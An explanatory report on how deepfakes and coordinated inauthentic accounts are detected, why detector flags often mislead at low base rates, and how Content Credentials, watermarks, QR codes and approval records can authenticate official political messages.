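The usual detector for clips is a classifier. Its developers collect real and fake clips, label them, and adjust the software until it gives the fakes higher scores. The user sets a threshold, and the software flags every clip that scores above it.

A classifier trained on real and fake clips can use any difference between them, such as a faint edge around a swapped face, a flicker between frames, or something unrelated to forgery. *FairTalking-Bench* (2026) tested detectors on real and fake videos of the same people and concluded that the detectors had partly relied on who was in a video. Such a detector may fail on a fake of a politician who was not in its training data.

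The traces of forgery also depend on the method used to make the clip. Many detectors were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of videos in which software had altered faces in real footage. Newer systems that generate a whole scene from a text prompt leave no boundary between real and fake parts of the picture.

Video platforms discard fine detail to make files smaller, which makes both old and new fakes harder to detect. In *MOTIF*, Affatato, Mandelli and colleagues (2026) imitated this by recompressing four test collections. They measured performance with AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random real clip. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Recompression lowered the AUC of four general-purpose detectors by an average of 0.246, about half the gap between a perfect detector and guessing.

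### From the laboratory to social media

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known measurement of this problem outside the laboratory. It uses 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people flagged in 2024 as possibly AI-made, either on social media or through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. The material came from 88 websites and included 52 languages.

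In tests by Chandra and colleagues, open-source detectors that had been nearly perfect on academic test sets did little better than chance. The paper reports average falls in AUC of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although its scores for the three video detectors work out to a fall of about 41%. The best commercial products did better, with accuracies of 78% for video, 89% for audio and 82% for images. The researchers estimated that trained human analysts would get at least 90% right.

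Partial edits caused some of the largest errors. Accuracy was 31% lower on videos that mixed real and fake faces, and 17% lower when the forger had changed something other than a face, such as an object or the location. Many video detectors rely on the assumption that a fake has an altered face throughout. Background music, which forgers often add, reduced the accuracy of audio detectors by about 18%, even after the researchers had retrained them on similar material.

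These results may understate the accuracy of video detectors, because people tended to submit clips they could not judge themselves. They probably overstate the accuracy of audio detectors, because when the researchers could not trace a recording's source, they labelled it fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed. The labels therefore partly depended on the kind of product being tested.

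Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested political material in particular. Of the 173 videos they took from social media, 141 were fake, so a program that always answered "fake" would have been right 81.5% of the time. All three commercial video tools did worse than that. The published rates imply that one of them, AI or Not, caught 117 of the fakes but also flagged 19 of the 32 genuine videos. Another, Hive Moderation, cleared 29 of the genuine videos but missed 93 fakes. (The paper describes Hive's errors as false alarms, but its totals add up only if they are missed fakes.)

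A different threshold would have improved Hive's results, since it ranked fakes above real videos fairly well. But as Lin and colleagues point out, users can rarely find the right threshold, because they would need a set of clips they already knew to be real or fake. The tools did better on still images, where the best, Reality Defender, was right 93.5% of the time.

Older detectors do even worse on video from newer generators. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven recent systems, including Google's Veo 3.1, to generate 2,420 five-second clips of people speaking in public, and compared them with 271 real clips. Nine detectors trained on FaceForensics++ scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on this collection, down from between 0.76 and 0.94 on an earlier one.

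| Detector | Material | AUC on older test sets | AUC on newer material |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Video | 0.96 | 0.63 (Deepfake-Eval-2024) |
| AASIST | Audio | 1.00 | 0.43 (Deepfake-Eval-2024) |
| NPR | Images | 0.98 | 0.53 (Deepfake-Eval-2024) |
| DFD-FCG | Video | 0.94 | 0.50 (DF26) |
| GenD-PE | Video | 0.90 | 0.70 (DF26) |

Retraining a detector helps, but unpredictably. When Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on clips from a single generator, HunyuanVideo, it scored above 0.93 on three commercial generators it was not trained on, but only 0.70 on a fourth. Retraining it on clips from another generator, LTX, made it slightly worse on average.

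Developers can also retrain detectors continually. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) describe a system from their company, BitMind, that learns from an ongoing contest between people who make fakes and people who try to catch them. As BitMind released updates, the system's AUC for video rose from 0.864 to 0.936 on fakes from generators that were absent from an older version's training. BitMind was testing its own product, but it also reported that the system caught only 24% of the fake videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024 when the threshold was set so that 1% of real clips triggered an alarm.

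A detector may need only a few examples to recognize fakes from new generators. The one in *Harnessing CLIP and DINO* (2026) caught an average of 96% of face images from recent generators after training on 10 samples, and 99.6% after 100. However, the test contained only fakes, so a detector that also labels many real images as fake could score just as well.

### What people can see

People are not a dependable substitute. Shykula and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 56 papers by Alexander Diel and others, which put human accuracy near chance. Results vary a lot between studies. *Is this real?* reviews experiments in which people judged 58% to 89% of videos correctly, but at most 60% to 65% of still faces. Participants often overestimated their own ability.

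In *DF26*, about 118 volunteers, most of them students at technical universities, watched short silent clips. They caught 52.6% of the fakes from the new generators and recognised 76% of the real clips. The paper's subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", overstates the result, because the volunteers called 52.6% of the fakes "fake" but only 24% of the real clips. If they had only been guessing, the two rates would have been about equal.

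When LTX generated a video from the first frame of a real one, volunteers called it fake 25% of the time, almost exactly as often as they called real footage fake. Three of the detectors had AUCs of about 0.80 to 0.84 on those clips, so software can sometimes detect traces that people cannot see.

People also struggle to detect fake voices. Listeners in *Warning*, a study of speech deepfakes, misjudged about a quarter of the clips, and hearing examples beforehand barely helped. Averaging many listeners' answers worked much better, with an AUC of about 0.95. A newsroom could do the same by asking several colleagues to judge a clip before they discuss it, but the foreign ministers who received voicemails from a fake Marco Rubio probably had no such group to consult.

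Experiments like these remove context to make the test fair. In practice, an aide who knows that the minister was in hospital that morning can expose a forgery that would fool every volunteer.

### Models of one politician

Investigators can usually compare a forged likeness of a politician with hours of genuine footage. This approach dates from *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* (2019), in which Agarwal, Farid and colleagues modelled how five American politicians move when they speak. Their software tracked 20 features: 16 facial movements such as raising an eyebrow, two rotations of the head and two measurements of the mouth. Barack Obama, for example, tends to tilt his head up when he smiles and down when he frowns.

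To capture such habits, the researchers measured how strongly each feature moved with every other feature during a ten-second clip:

number of pairs = 20 × 19 / 2 = 190

A model of Obama learned which combinations of these 190 correlations were normal for him and flagged clips that fell outside that range. The researchers trained it only on genuine footage, so they did not have to collect examples from every new generator. The method works because many fakes reproduce an impersonator's movements, while others change the mouth so that its movements no longer match the rest of the face.

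On ten-second clips, the Obama model had an AUC of 0.95 for face swaps and 0.83 for fakes that changed only the mouth. A version with fewer features did better on the mouth fakes, and compression barely affected it. But that version was trained on Obama's weekly addresses, and its AUC fell to 0.61 on interviews in which he looked at the interviewer or paused to think. Adding similar interviews to the training data raised the AUC to 0.82. Newsrooms would most want help with secretly recorded conversations, which would look even less like weekly addresses.

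*Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes* (Boháček and Farid, 2022) added shoulder, elbow and wrist movements, which brought the number of pairs to 496. Its model, trained on more than eight hours of Zelensky's public appearances, flagged every clip from the fake surrender video of March 2022. The model that won a large public detection contest, which had not been trained on footage of him, flagged 1.7% of the clips.

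The model also accepted 97% of genuine clips, but this figure may be optimistic. Each ten-second clip shared five seconds with the next, and the researchers split the clips randomly between training and testing, so the model had probably trained on parts of many test clips. The test also included only four deepfakes. Boháček and Farid expected hand gestures to remain a useful clue "for at least a few years", but generators that create the whole scene now create the hands too.

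More recent systems do not need a separate model for each politician. The one built by Affatato and colleagues learned from videos of thousands of people to tell individuals apart by their faces and movements. It checks a clip of a politician against a set of genuine reference videos. On clean video it scored 0.908, behind the best general detector at 0.952. After heavy compression it scored 0.862, while no general detector scored above 0.704. Comparison with genuine footage is therefore the better choice for a picture editor checking a heavily compressed clip of a well-known minister, though this system too was weak on some fakes that changed only the mouth.

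Investigators cannot compare a video of an invented person with genuine footage, because none exists. *Detecting Deepfake Talking Heads from Facial Biometric Anomalies* (2025) describes a method that avoids this problem by looking for unnatural patterns in the face itself. If Mia Clark, the fictitious woman behind the Russian research centre in Latin America, appeared in a video, the method could help to show that her face was artificial, but not who was using her identity.

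A model of a politician's movements may flag a synthetic video that he approved. *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a better check for such cases. It assumes that the voice is synthetic and tries to identify whose speech is driving it, since some of the driver's mannerisms survive in the output. *Micro-Expression-Aware Avatar Fingerprinting via Inter-Frame Feature Differencing* (2026) applies the idea to video. This approach would work for a politician who performs live through an avatar, but not for an avatar that reads typed text, because anyone could have typed it.

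### Accounts that behave alike

An account that reposts a politician's message looks harmless by itself, even if it is one of the thousand accounts that did this for the Russian operation Doppelgänger. Investigators therefore look for groups of accounts that behave in the same unusual ways. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) describes the usual procedure, in which investigators choose a suspicious behaviour, record which accounts engage in it, connect the accounts that resemble each other, and search the resulting network for groups.

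To compare accounts, software turns each one into a vector, or list of numbers. For links, each number shows how often the account shared a particular web address, with extra weight for addresses that few others shared. For posting times, the numbers can count posts in each hour. For text, a language model can convert posts into numbers that reflect their meaning. The software then calculates the cosine similarity of two accounts, *a* and *b*:

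cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (√(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + b₂² + … + bₙ²))

Suppose one account's numbers for three links are 3, 2 and 0, and another's are 3, 1 and 0. Their similarity is 11 / (√13 × √10), or about 0.96. An account that shared only the third link would have a similarity of 0 with both. Because of the division, a busy account and a quiet one can match if they share the same links in similar proportions.

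Investigators then remove the weak connections. In one check, *Socio-Linguistic Characteristics of Coordinated Inauthentic Accounts* (2023) kept only the most similar 0.5% of accounts. Another method keeps accounts with many connections to other well-connected accounts. Fifty accounts run by one operator should all resemble each other, while a real user may resemble one or two people by chance.

In *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023), Luceri, Pantè and colleagues tested these methods on 49 million tweets from state campaigns in six countries and from ordinary users who discussed the same subjects. The table gives the AUC for each behaviour at the best threshold they found for removing weak connections.

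| What the accounts share | AUC | Effect of varied AI-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Similar wording | 0.52 | Weakens the signal |
| Rapid reposts of the same users | 0.62 | None |
| The same sequence of hashtags | 0.68 | Weakens it if the model varies the hashtags |
| The same reposts | 0.69 | None |
| The same links | 0.72 | None |

No single behaviour was a good signal. When Luceri and colleagues combined all five and looked for well-connected accounts, the AUC rose to 0.84. They left out synchronised posting times, which had not worked well in their tests. Operators can now also disguise timing. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites evidence that coordinated accounts vary their posting intervals and imitate the language of the communities they enter.

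Similar wording was already the weakest signal in these campaigns, which ended before ChatGPT existed. AI rewording weakens it further, and *TeleTwin* (2026) warns that language models make surface signals easy to avoid. Software that compares meaning may still recognise a reworded or translated message, and *TeleTwin* was built partly to test how often it does. But comparing meaning also flags people who simply agree, such as two residents who each write a letter saying that a new water heater costs too much.

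Even if operators reword their posts, their accounts still have to link to a cloned news site if they want readers to visit it, and repost a post if they want it to look popular. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024) looked for shared links within and across platforms before the 2024 American election. Operators can spread their links over more websites, but they have to register and maintain those sites. Some systems combine several weak clues. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes software that can pick out accounts that post at the same times and also use similar AI-generated sentence structures.

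Real supporters also coordinate. When a trade union emails its members a link, hundreds of them may share it within the hour. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) was especially strict about removing weak connections between accounts to avoid accusing such people, at the risk of missing more loosely organised campaigns. A dense group shows that accounts act together, but investigators need other evidence to show that they are fake, such as creation dates, stolen photographs or the platform's records of who logged in from where.

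The method also needs a lot of shared behaviour. The seven journalists invented by Iranian operators, for example, left very little to compare. An agency that receives comments by email sees no reposts or followers.

### AI-written text

Testing each letter for AI authorship instead may give such an agency unreliable results. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) reports that people recognise AI text only 50% to 52% of the time, and calls automated detection unreliable for short or deliberately disguised passages. OpenAI released a detector in January 2023 that caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, and withdrew it that July. The same year, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by non-native speakers.

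Those detectors are old, but even a much better one, with a false-positive rate of 1%, would lead an agency that tested 20,000 genuine letters to wrongly accuse 200 residents. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026) looks for coordination across platforms and avoids claims that AI wrote a particular text, which it describes as brittle. Agencies have another reason to avoid such claims, because real residents also use AI to write letters.

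### Why most flagged clips may be genuine

When fakes are rare, even a good detector mostly raises false alarms. Suppose an election office scans 10,000 clips, of which 1% are fake. Its detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real clips. It will catch 90 of the 100 fakes, but it will also flag 495 of the 9,900 real clips. The share of flagged clips that are fake is:

90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

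About 85% of the flagged clips are genuine, even though the detector catches nine out of ten fakes. A stricter threshold would not necessarily solve the problem. For difficult videos, Miyachi and Uys reported that 24% of fakes were caught and 1% of real clips were flagged. At those rates, the office would catch 24 fakes and raise 99 false alarms. Only about 20% of the flagged clips would be fake, and the office would miss 76 fakes instead of 10.

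An election official should therefore not call a clip fake, or ask a platform to remove it, only because a detector flagged it. The flag is more useful for deciding what to check first. Checking the 585 flagged clips in the example would take almost 100 hours at ten minutes each, so a small office would also have to rank them by how much harm they could do. A fake announcement that a polling station has moved is urgent on election morning, and staff can check it without a detector by comparing it with what the office has published. Digital signatures could let voters check such announcements too.

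The detector would be more useful to a newsroom that checked only clips its reporters already doubted. If half of those clips were fake, about 95% of the ones it flagged at the same threshold would be fake. Reporters who quote a detector's accuracy without considering where a clip came from can therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate the chance that a flagged clip is fake. Wrongly calling a genuine recording fake would also give the politician in it an excuse to dismiss it.

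A second detector would help if it made different mistakes. With the same error rates and independent errors, both detectors would flag 81 of the 100 fakes and about 25 of the 9,900 real clips, so 77% of the clips flagged twice would be fake. But detectors trained on the same collections probably make many of the same mistakes. An independent check is more likely to come from reporting. Deepfake-Eval-2024 did not rely on software alone to label its clips, and traced many of them to an original speech or photograph. A reporter can do the same and also call people who were in the room.

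### Figures that are openly artificial

When Diella addressed the Albanian parliament, a perfect detector would have shown deputies that the speaker was AI-generated, which Rama had already announced, but not who had written the speech. It also would not have exposed the Russian research centre through its local staff, because they were real people.

Whether Victoria Shi may speak for Ukraine depends on the foreign ministry's authority and on whether it approved her words. A classifier cannot determine either from her face or voice.

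## Proving where an official message came from

The issuer of a genuine message can attach provenance information, which lets other people check where the message came from. Viewers can then recognise the real statement without having to spot every fake. Detection tools instead examine a suspect clip for signs of forgery. EBU (2025), the alliance of European public broadcasters, recommends using both together. A ministry that signs its own videos does not have to keep up with each new AI generator, but viewers cannot use its signatures to judge videos it did not issue.

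### How Content Credentials work

The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The standard's signed records are called Content Credentials.

Suppose a health minister records a video recalling a contaminated batch of baby formula. The ministry's software first writes statements about the file, which C2PA calls assertions. These can cover when the video was made, which tools were used, what was edited and whether AI generated any of it.

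The software then ties these statements to the video with a hash function, *H*, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters:

h = H(video)

Changing a single frame produces a different *h*, and nobody can practically construct another video with the same one.

Next comes the digital signature. The software holds a private key, which is a secret number, and anyone can have the matching public key. In simplified form:

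signature = Sign(private key, statements + h)

Anyone can use the public key to confirm that this signature belongs to these statements and this video. A forger who changes the batch number on screen also changes *h*, and cannot sign the new value without the private key.

Anyone can create a pair of keys and call themselves the health ministry. The signer therefore needs a certificate from a certificate authority, a company or office that confirms who holds the key. Secure websites rely on the same kind of certificate (C2PA, 2025). The viewer's software then checks whether the certificate leads back to an authority on a list of trusted issuers.

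C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) explains that a "valid" result means the record and the content are intact, but the signer could be anyone. A "trusted" result means the signer is also on C2PA's list. A forger can use their own certificate to sign a fake message from a minister and get a valid result, so viewers have to check who signed it.

### What a record proves

A valid record is evidence that nobody has changed the protected parts of the file since it was signed. It cannot reveal events that nobody recorded or show that a scene is true (*Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, 2026). If the minister lies about when she learned of the contamination, the signature on her statement will still be valid. In January 2026 the White House's official X account posted an altered photograph, which The Intercept (2026) checked for traces of Google's AI. A White House signature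 on that photograph would have correctly identified who issued it.

A missing provenance record does not show whether something is genuine or fake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes these records as evidence when present and "silent when absent". Most genuine media has no record, and a secret recording of the minister admitting that she delayed the recall would not have the ministry's signature either.

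The standard's supporters are less consistent about this. C2PA's explainer answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials, and its deployment guidance advises caution. IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry, hopes that a missing record will one day be enough to suggest that content might not be trustworthy, which would suit press offices much better than whistle-blowers.

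Even a valid result is less certain than the mathematics suggests. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) examines the standard and several checking tools. After a photographer showed that a Nikon camera could be made to sign an AI image, Nikon revoked the camera's certificate. Months later, one tool still reported the image's signature as valid and another reported it as invalid, but neither reported the revocation. The researchers also replaced the date on one signed image and the location on another, and the tools did not detect either change.

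IPTC replies that newer versions of the standard have fixed problems in early ones. But Golaszewski and colleagues tested versions 2.2 to 2.4 and found that version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns, although version 2.3 and one phone included some of their suggestions. They advise against relying on the system for journalism or legal evidence yet. A newsroom can treat a ministry's signature as a strong clue, but it should still call the ministry before reporting a resignation.

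Provenance records can also fail verification as they age. An image that Arizona's secretary of state signed in January 2025 passed the check that month but failed it a year later, although the file had not changed. Expired certificates are part of the cause. US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months, and a voter may most want to prove what a politician promised when the next election comes.

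### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden signal in the picture or sound itself. Software adds it by making changes too small for people to notice, and a matching detector looks for the pattern. Google's version, SynthID, marks media that Google's AI has generated or edited. Google says the mark can survive cropping and compression, and that people can check for it with its Gemini chatbot. IPTC reports that OpenAI has announced it will use SynthID too.

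Finding SynthID in a video of the health minister would show that one of these companies' tools had probably been used to make or edit it. It would not show who used the tool or whether the minister agreed. Her own staff might have used Google's AI to tidy up the background of a genuine statement. If the detector finds nothing, the video could be real or come from a generator that adds no such mark.

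Some AI companies do not mark the media their tools generate. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) found that a version of OpenAI's video generator Sora for software developers added neither Content Credentials nor a visible watermark. South Korea and China require AI companies to label generated media, but a forger can choose a tool whose makers ignore such rules.

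Watermarks can also connect a file to a signed record. The record contains much more information than a watermark, but ordinary copying often removes it from the file. A watermark has room for little more than a reference number, but software can use that number to find a copy of the full record in an online database. This helps the health ministry too, because it can watermark a genuine video made without AI.

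Software can also calculate a fingerprint, a number based on how the media looks or sounds, and compare it with stored fingerprints. Similar files produce similar fingerprints, whereas the hash in a signed record changes completely after the smallest edit. Fingerprints can therefore help find the original of a compressed copy, but they sometimes match the wrong file.

In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) compared signed records, watermarks and fingerprints and found none foolproof. They recommend combining a securely signed record with a watermark that can recover the record. They warn about attacks that make genuine media look synthetic or synthetic media look genuine, and they expect that states could defeat all three methods. The combination is most useful against accidental loss of the record and amateur forgers.

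### Following the minister's video

A parent can download the recall video from the ministry's website and open it in a checking tool to see who signed it and whether anyone has changed it since. She also knows which website she is on, and most people are more used to relying on that.

The press office then posts the video on a social platform. The platform re-encodes it to save space, so the file no longer matches the hash. The platform usually discards the record too. The parent can still see which account posted the video, and the platform may display a label if it read the record before discarding it. A watermark may still lead her to the stored record if she has a tool that looks for watermarks.

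Another parent takes a screenshot of the frame that shows the batch number. The screenshot is a new image with no signed record, no sound and perhaps no account name. If the watermark survives, it can lead to the original video's record, but it does not prove that the screenshot matches the video. Somebody could have changed one digit of the batch number and left the watermark readable. IPTC suggests storing a small picture of the original alongside the record, so that people can compare it with the screenshot.

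A grandfather who receives the screenshot in a messaging app may have only a compressed picture, a caption and the name of the relative who forwarded it. He would do better to look for the recall on the ministry's website than to upload the picture to a checking tool. This works even if the picture has lost all its technical marks, as long as the ministry publishes all its recalls in one place that people can find.

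Deepfakes of the French ambassador and Guinean politicians had circulated in Guinea, where most people who follow the US embassy do so through Facebook on their phones. The embassy therefore began adding signed records and invisible watermarks to pictures of American officials. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *How the U.S. Embassy in Guinea fights misinformation with digital watermarks* describes how a visible notice on each picture directs people to the embassy's verification page.

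To check a picture, they have to save it and upload it to that page. They cannot scan it with the phone that is displaying it, and mobile browsers did not support the extensions that make checking easier on a computer. An adviser at Digimarc, which built the system, admitted, "It's not the best user experience". The embassy's followers responded well to the tool, but the article gives no figures for how many people used it or how many fakes they caught.

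### Victoria Shi's QR codes

Videos of Victoria Shi, the digital persona of Ukraine's foreign ministry, carry QR codes that link to the same text on the ministry's site. According to Odessa Journal's *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs has introduced a digital persona*, a video is not authentic if the code is missing or leads to another website.

The code is part of the visible picture, so it often survives the re-encoding and screenshots that remove a signed record, and phones can read it without special software. It also leads people to words the ministry has published under its own name.

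But a forger can meet both conditions by copying a genuine code. Suppose Shi announces that the consulate in Warsaw will close on Monday. A forger makes a video in which she tells Ukrainians in Poland that the consulate has stopped renewing passports, and adds the code from the real announcement. The code leads to the ministry's real website. Viewers can detect the forgery only by reading the text there, which is about Monday's closure and doesn't mention passports.

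Because a QR code contains a web address and no information about the video around it, a viewer has to read the linked page and compare it with what Shi said. A Content Credential includes the video's hash, so it would fail the check if a forger copied it onto a different video.

Comparing the text is easy when the forgery is about another subject, but harder when the forger has changed one date in a three-minute statement or cut an exception. Some viewers will stop checking as soon as the ministry's site opens, and for them the copied code makes the forgery more convincing. The ministry could reduce this risk by showing the original video at the top of each page and telling people to compare it with the one they saw.

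Viewers also have to check the web address, since the Russian operation Doppelgänger has shown how readily forgers can clone whole websites. Whoever controls the real page can edit it later, so a viewer who finds a mismatch may not know whether someone forged the video or the ministry changed the text. A dated public archive or a signature on the text would help.

### What social platforms keep and display

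Proving where the minister's video came from depends on how platforms treat its record, and the results so far are poor. In October 2025, The Washington Post made a fake video with Sora, confirmed that it carried a Content Credentials record, and posted it on eight social platforms. All eight removed the record. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to open.

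The same month, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported on a larger test in which it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta often failed to label media from their own AI tools.

Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of what Indicator posted, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October, though the results also depended on which tool made the media and which device Indicator used to upload it.

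Some failures occurred because companies put the information in different places. Meta's AI tool did not seem to add Content Credentials, although Meta helps run C2PA. Itused an older, unsigned field for image information instead. Instagram recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. IPTC explains that they apparently were not reading that field. Companies could fix this fairly easily.

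Checking a suspicious file directly is not yet a good alternative. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one.

These tests used AI-generated media, and a platform can label a fake without keeping a ministry's signature on a genuine video. The platforms' removal of the provenance record is therefore more relevant to official messages. According to IPTC, in July 2026 LinkedIn displayed a small icon on images with valid credentials but still removed the record from the copy it showed. Users could see who had signed an image but could not verify the signature from that copy.

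### Who signs

Few governments are known to sign their output, and the best-documented cases are small. Arizona's secretary of state, who oversees the state's elections, began a pilot with Microsoft and the verification company Truepic in January 2025. Truepic's *Fontes Promotes a Transparent Digital Environment on Opening Day* (2025) quotes him comparing the credentials to "a blue checkmark for photos and videos". The comparison is risky because people may take a checkmark to mean that the content is true. The embassy in Guinea also ran its system as a pilot. C2PA reports that the Pentagon's public media site displays credentials.

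Security agencies have encouraged others to follow. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Content Credentials* (2025), guidance from the National Security Agency and its partners abroad, told organisations to start preparing without waiting for a solution to every unusual case.

France Télévisions signs its daily news broadcast as a finished video file. Leica released the first consumer camera with Content Credentials in October 2023. Nikon, Canon and Sony have followed with professional models, and Google's Pixel phones also support the credentials. A press photographer's signed picture of the minister at a news conference is especially useful because it does not depend on the ministry, which might later want to deny what she said.

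In July 2026, IPTC knew of no broadcaster using the standard for live streaming, although several companies had demonstrated this use. A speech in parliament or an election-night statement may therefore spread for hours before anyone publishes a signed version.

### The office's signature and the minister's approval

C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* explains that since version 2.0 of the core standard, the main signature has identified a machine, such as a camera or an editing program. A trusted signature on the recall video would therefore belong to neither the minister nor the ministry, though viewers may assume that the minister signed it. The ministry has to add its name in a separate signed statement called an identity assertion, which another group, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), designed.

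This second signature shows which office issued the message, but not whether an elected person wrote, read or approved it. In CAWG's draft *Identity Assertion* (2024), a signature generally means that the named person or organisation authorised the media or helped make it. In one of its examples, a candidate's communications director signs everything in the campaign's name, and the candidate may not have seen any of it. The draft also allows someone other than the named person to hold the key, so an aide could sign as the minister.

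The office's signature is often enough to authenticate an official message. When a ministry recalls baby formula, parents need to know that the recall came from the ministry, and it matters little whether the minister read the script or left it to the head of food safety. A politician's own involvement matters more when a message claims to express their judgement or makes a personal promise. For example, a signature from the Tirana municipality would not have shown whether the detained mayor, Erion Veliaj, had approved his avatar's pledge of free school meals.

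An approval record could fill this gap. CAWG's draft provides part of what is needed, since it lets several people sign the same file and lets one endorse another's signature. The ministry could confirm that a key belongs to the minister, who would then sign for herself. But the draft's recommended roles, which include creator, editor, publisher and sponsor, do not include an approver. Typing "approved by the minister" into the file would achieve little, because the signing software does not confirm information that a person has entered, as the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions* explains.

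| What the record would contain | What it would prevent or reveal |
|---|---|
| The approver's name and office, and any delegation of the minister's power | A junior official's decision passing for the minister's |
| Hashes of the final script and the finished video | Somebody editing the message after she approved it |
| What she did: wrote it, read it, watched it or only authorised the system | A general permission passing for a personal statement |
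| The time of approval | Approval in bulk, or by someone who had already left office |
| Any later correction or withdrawal | An old statement circulating as current policy |
| The office that will answer questions about it | A message that nobody will defend |

For a live chatbot, the minister could sign the instructions and limits she approved in advance, along with the date her permission expires. Each answer could then carry a note saying that she had approved the system but no official had read the reply. With such a note, PMX AI's suggestion about paying Sabah in instalments would have been much harder to mistake for a hint from Malaysia's prime minister.

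No record can prove that someone read what she signed, but approval times could expose rubber-stamping. An official who cleared 200 statements in four hours would have spent an average of 72 seconds on each. Auditors or members of parliament could then ask how carefully she had checked them. The record also couldn't show that a minister had approved a statement herself if an aide kept her key, so she would need to control it herself and be able to cancel it quickly.

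Publishing every approver's name could expose junior staff to harassment, or let a minister blame them for her own policy. A ministry could name the responsible office publicly and disclose the individual's name only to auditors and courts. But the public has good reason to know whether a minister approved a statement made in her own voice.

### Anonymous speakers

Dissidents and confidential sources have good reason not to sign their material. In IPTC's guidance, the consultant Paul Reinitz says, "You can't have both complete anonymity and verified authenticity". Proof of personhood can show that an unnamed speaker is a real person, but not that her video is genuine. Reinitz suggests that such a speaker prove her identity to a news organisation, which then signs the material in its own name.

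A newsroom outside Venezuela could sign the bulletins of the Venezuelan reporters behind the avatars La Chama and El Pana. Viewers would then know which organisation vouched for the bulletins without learning the reporters' names. The newsroom would still have to protect its own files, because a leak could identify all the reporters at once.

The record can also endanger people, since a camera may note the time, place and device. IPTC says many tools do not yet properly support removing these details from a signed history. It advises publishers to delete the whole history and sign a new record containing only what they are willing to confirm. Viewers then lose the link to the camera and have to trust the publisher.

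People who check a video may need privacy too. If their software checks with a certificate authority that a dissident group's certificate is still valid, the authority may learn that somebody is looking at the group's material. Partly for this reason, the standard makes such checks optional, but software that skips them can accept revoked certificates. Golaszewski and colleagues recommend letting software download a list of revoked certificates, so that it does not have to inquire about a particular one.

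The danger for anonymous speakers would grow if platforms began to hide or downgrade unsigned media. A government could then limit the reach of an exile's videos without banning them, by stopping her from getting the certificate needed to sign them.

### Control over trust lists

Whoever keeps a list of trusted signers has considerable power. C2PA's main list covers tools, and 54 products from 31 companies had passed its checks by May 2026, with others waiting. IPTC keeps a separate list of news publishers and approves each application, but it does not judge whether a publisher's journalism is good or true. An identity certificate costs from hundreds to a few thousand dollars a year, which is trivial for a ministry but might deter a village newspaper.

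People can also misunderstand what being on a list means. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Reading CAWG identity assertions* lists several kinds of verified identity, from a government document to control of a website or social media account. The International Burke Institute, the fake research body that Russian operators promoted, could presumably have proved that it controlled its own website, and a label that simply called it "verified" would have helped the operators.

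The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using the CAWG identity assertion* warns that some identifiers are so easy to create that an attacker could claim any identity. The initiative's software therefore trusts only issuers on an expressly approved list.

W3C's *Verifiable Credentials for Recognition v0.9* (2026) proposes letting governments, industry groups or individuals each publish lists of the people and organisations they recognise, so that no single body could shut a speaker out everywhere. After a disputed election, for example, two rivals might both sign statements as president, and whoever ran a single global list would have to choose between them. With competing lists, viewers' software could show which governments or institutions recognised each signature. Viewers would need to know whose lists their software used, and most would probably keep whichever ones came with their phones.

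## How labels, warnings and doubt affect audiences

A label on a forged video of a minister is useful if it makes viewers doubt the forgery without making them doubt genuine footage. Researchers have tested this mainly with survey experiments, in which they randomly choose who sees a label.

### What labels do to belief

Labels reduce belief in misleading images, but only slightly. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with AI-generated images that journalists or fact-checkers had flagged as misleading. People who saw a label believed the posts less than people who saw none, by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other. That would move someone with average belief to roughly the 40th to 42nd percentile.

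The effect of a label depended on its wording. The label "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, and "manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. A label saying that the image was AI-made and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34. The "AI-generated" label had almost no effect on whether people said they would share the post, perhaps because people also share things that amuse them.

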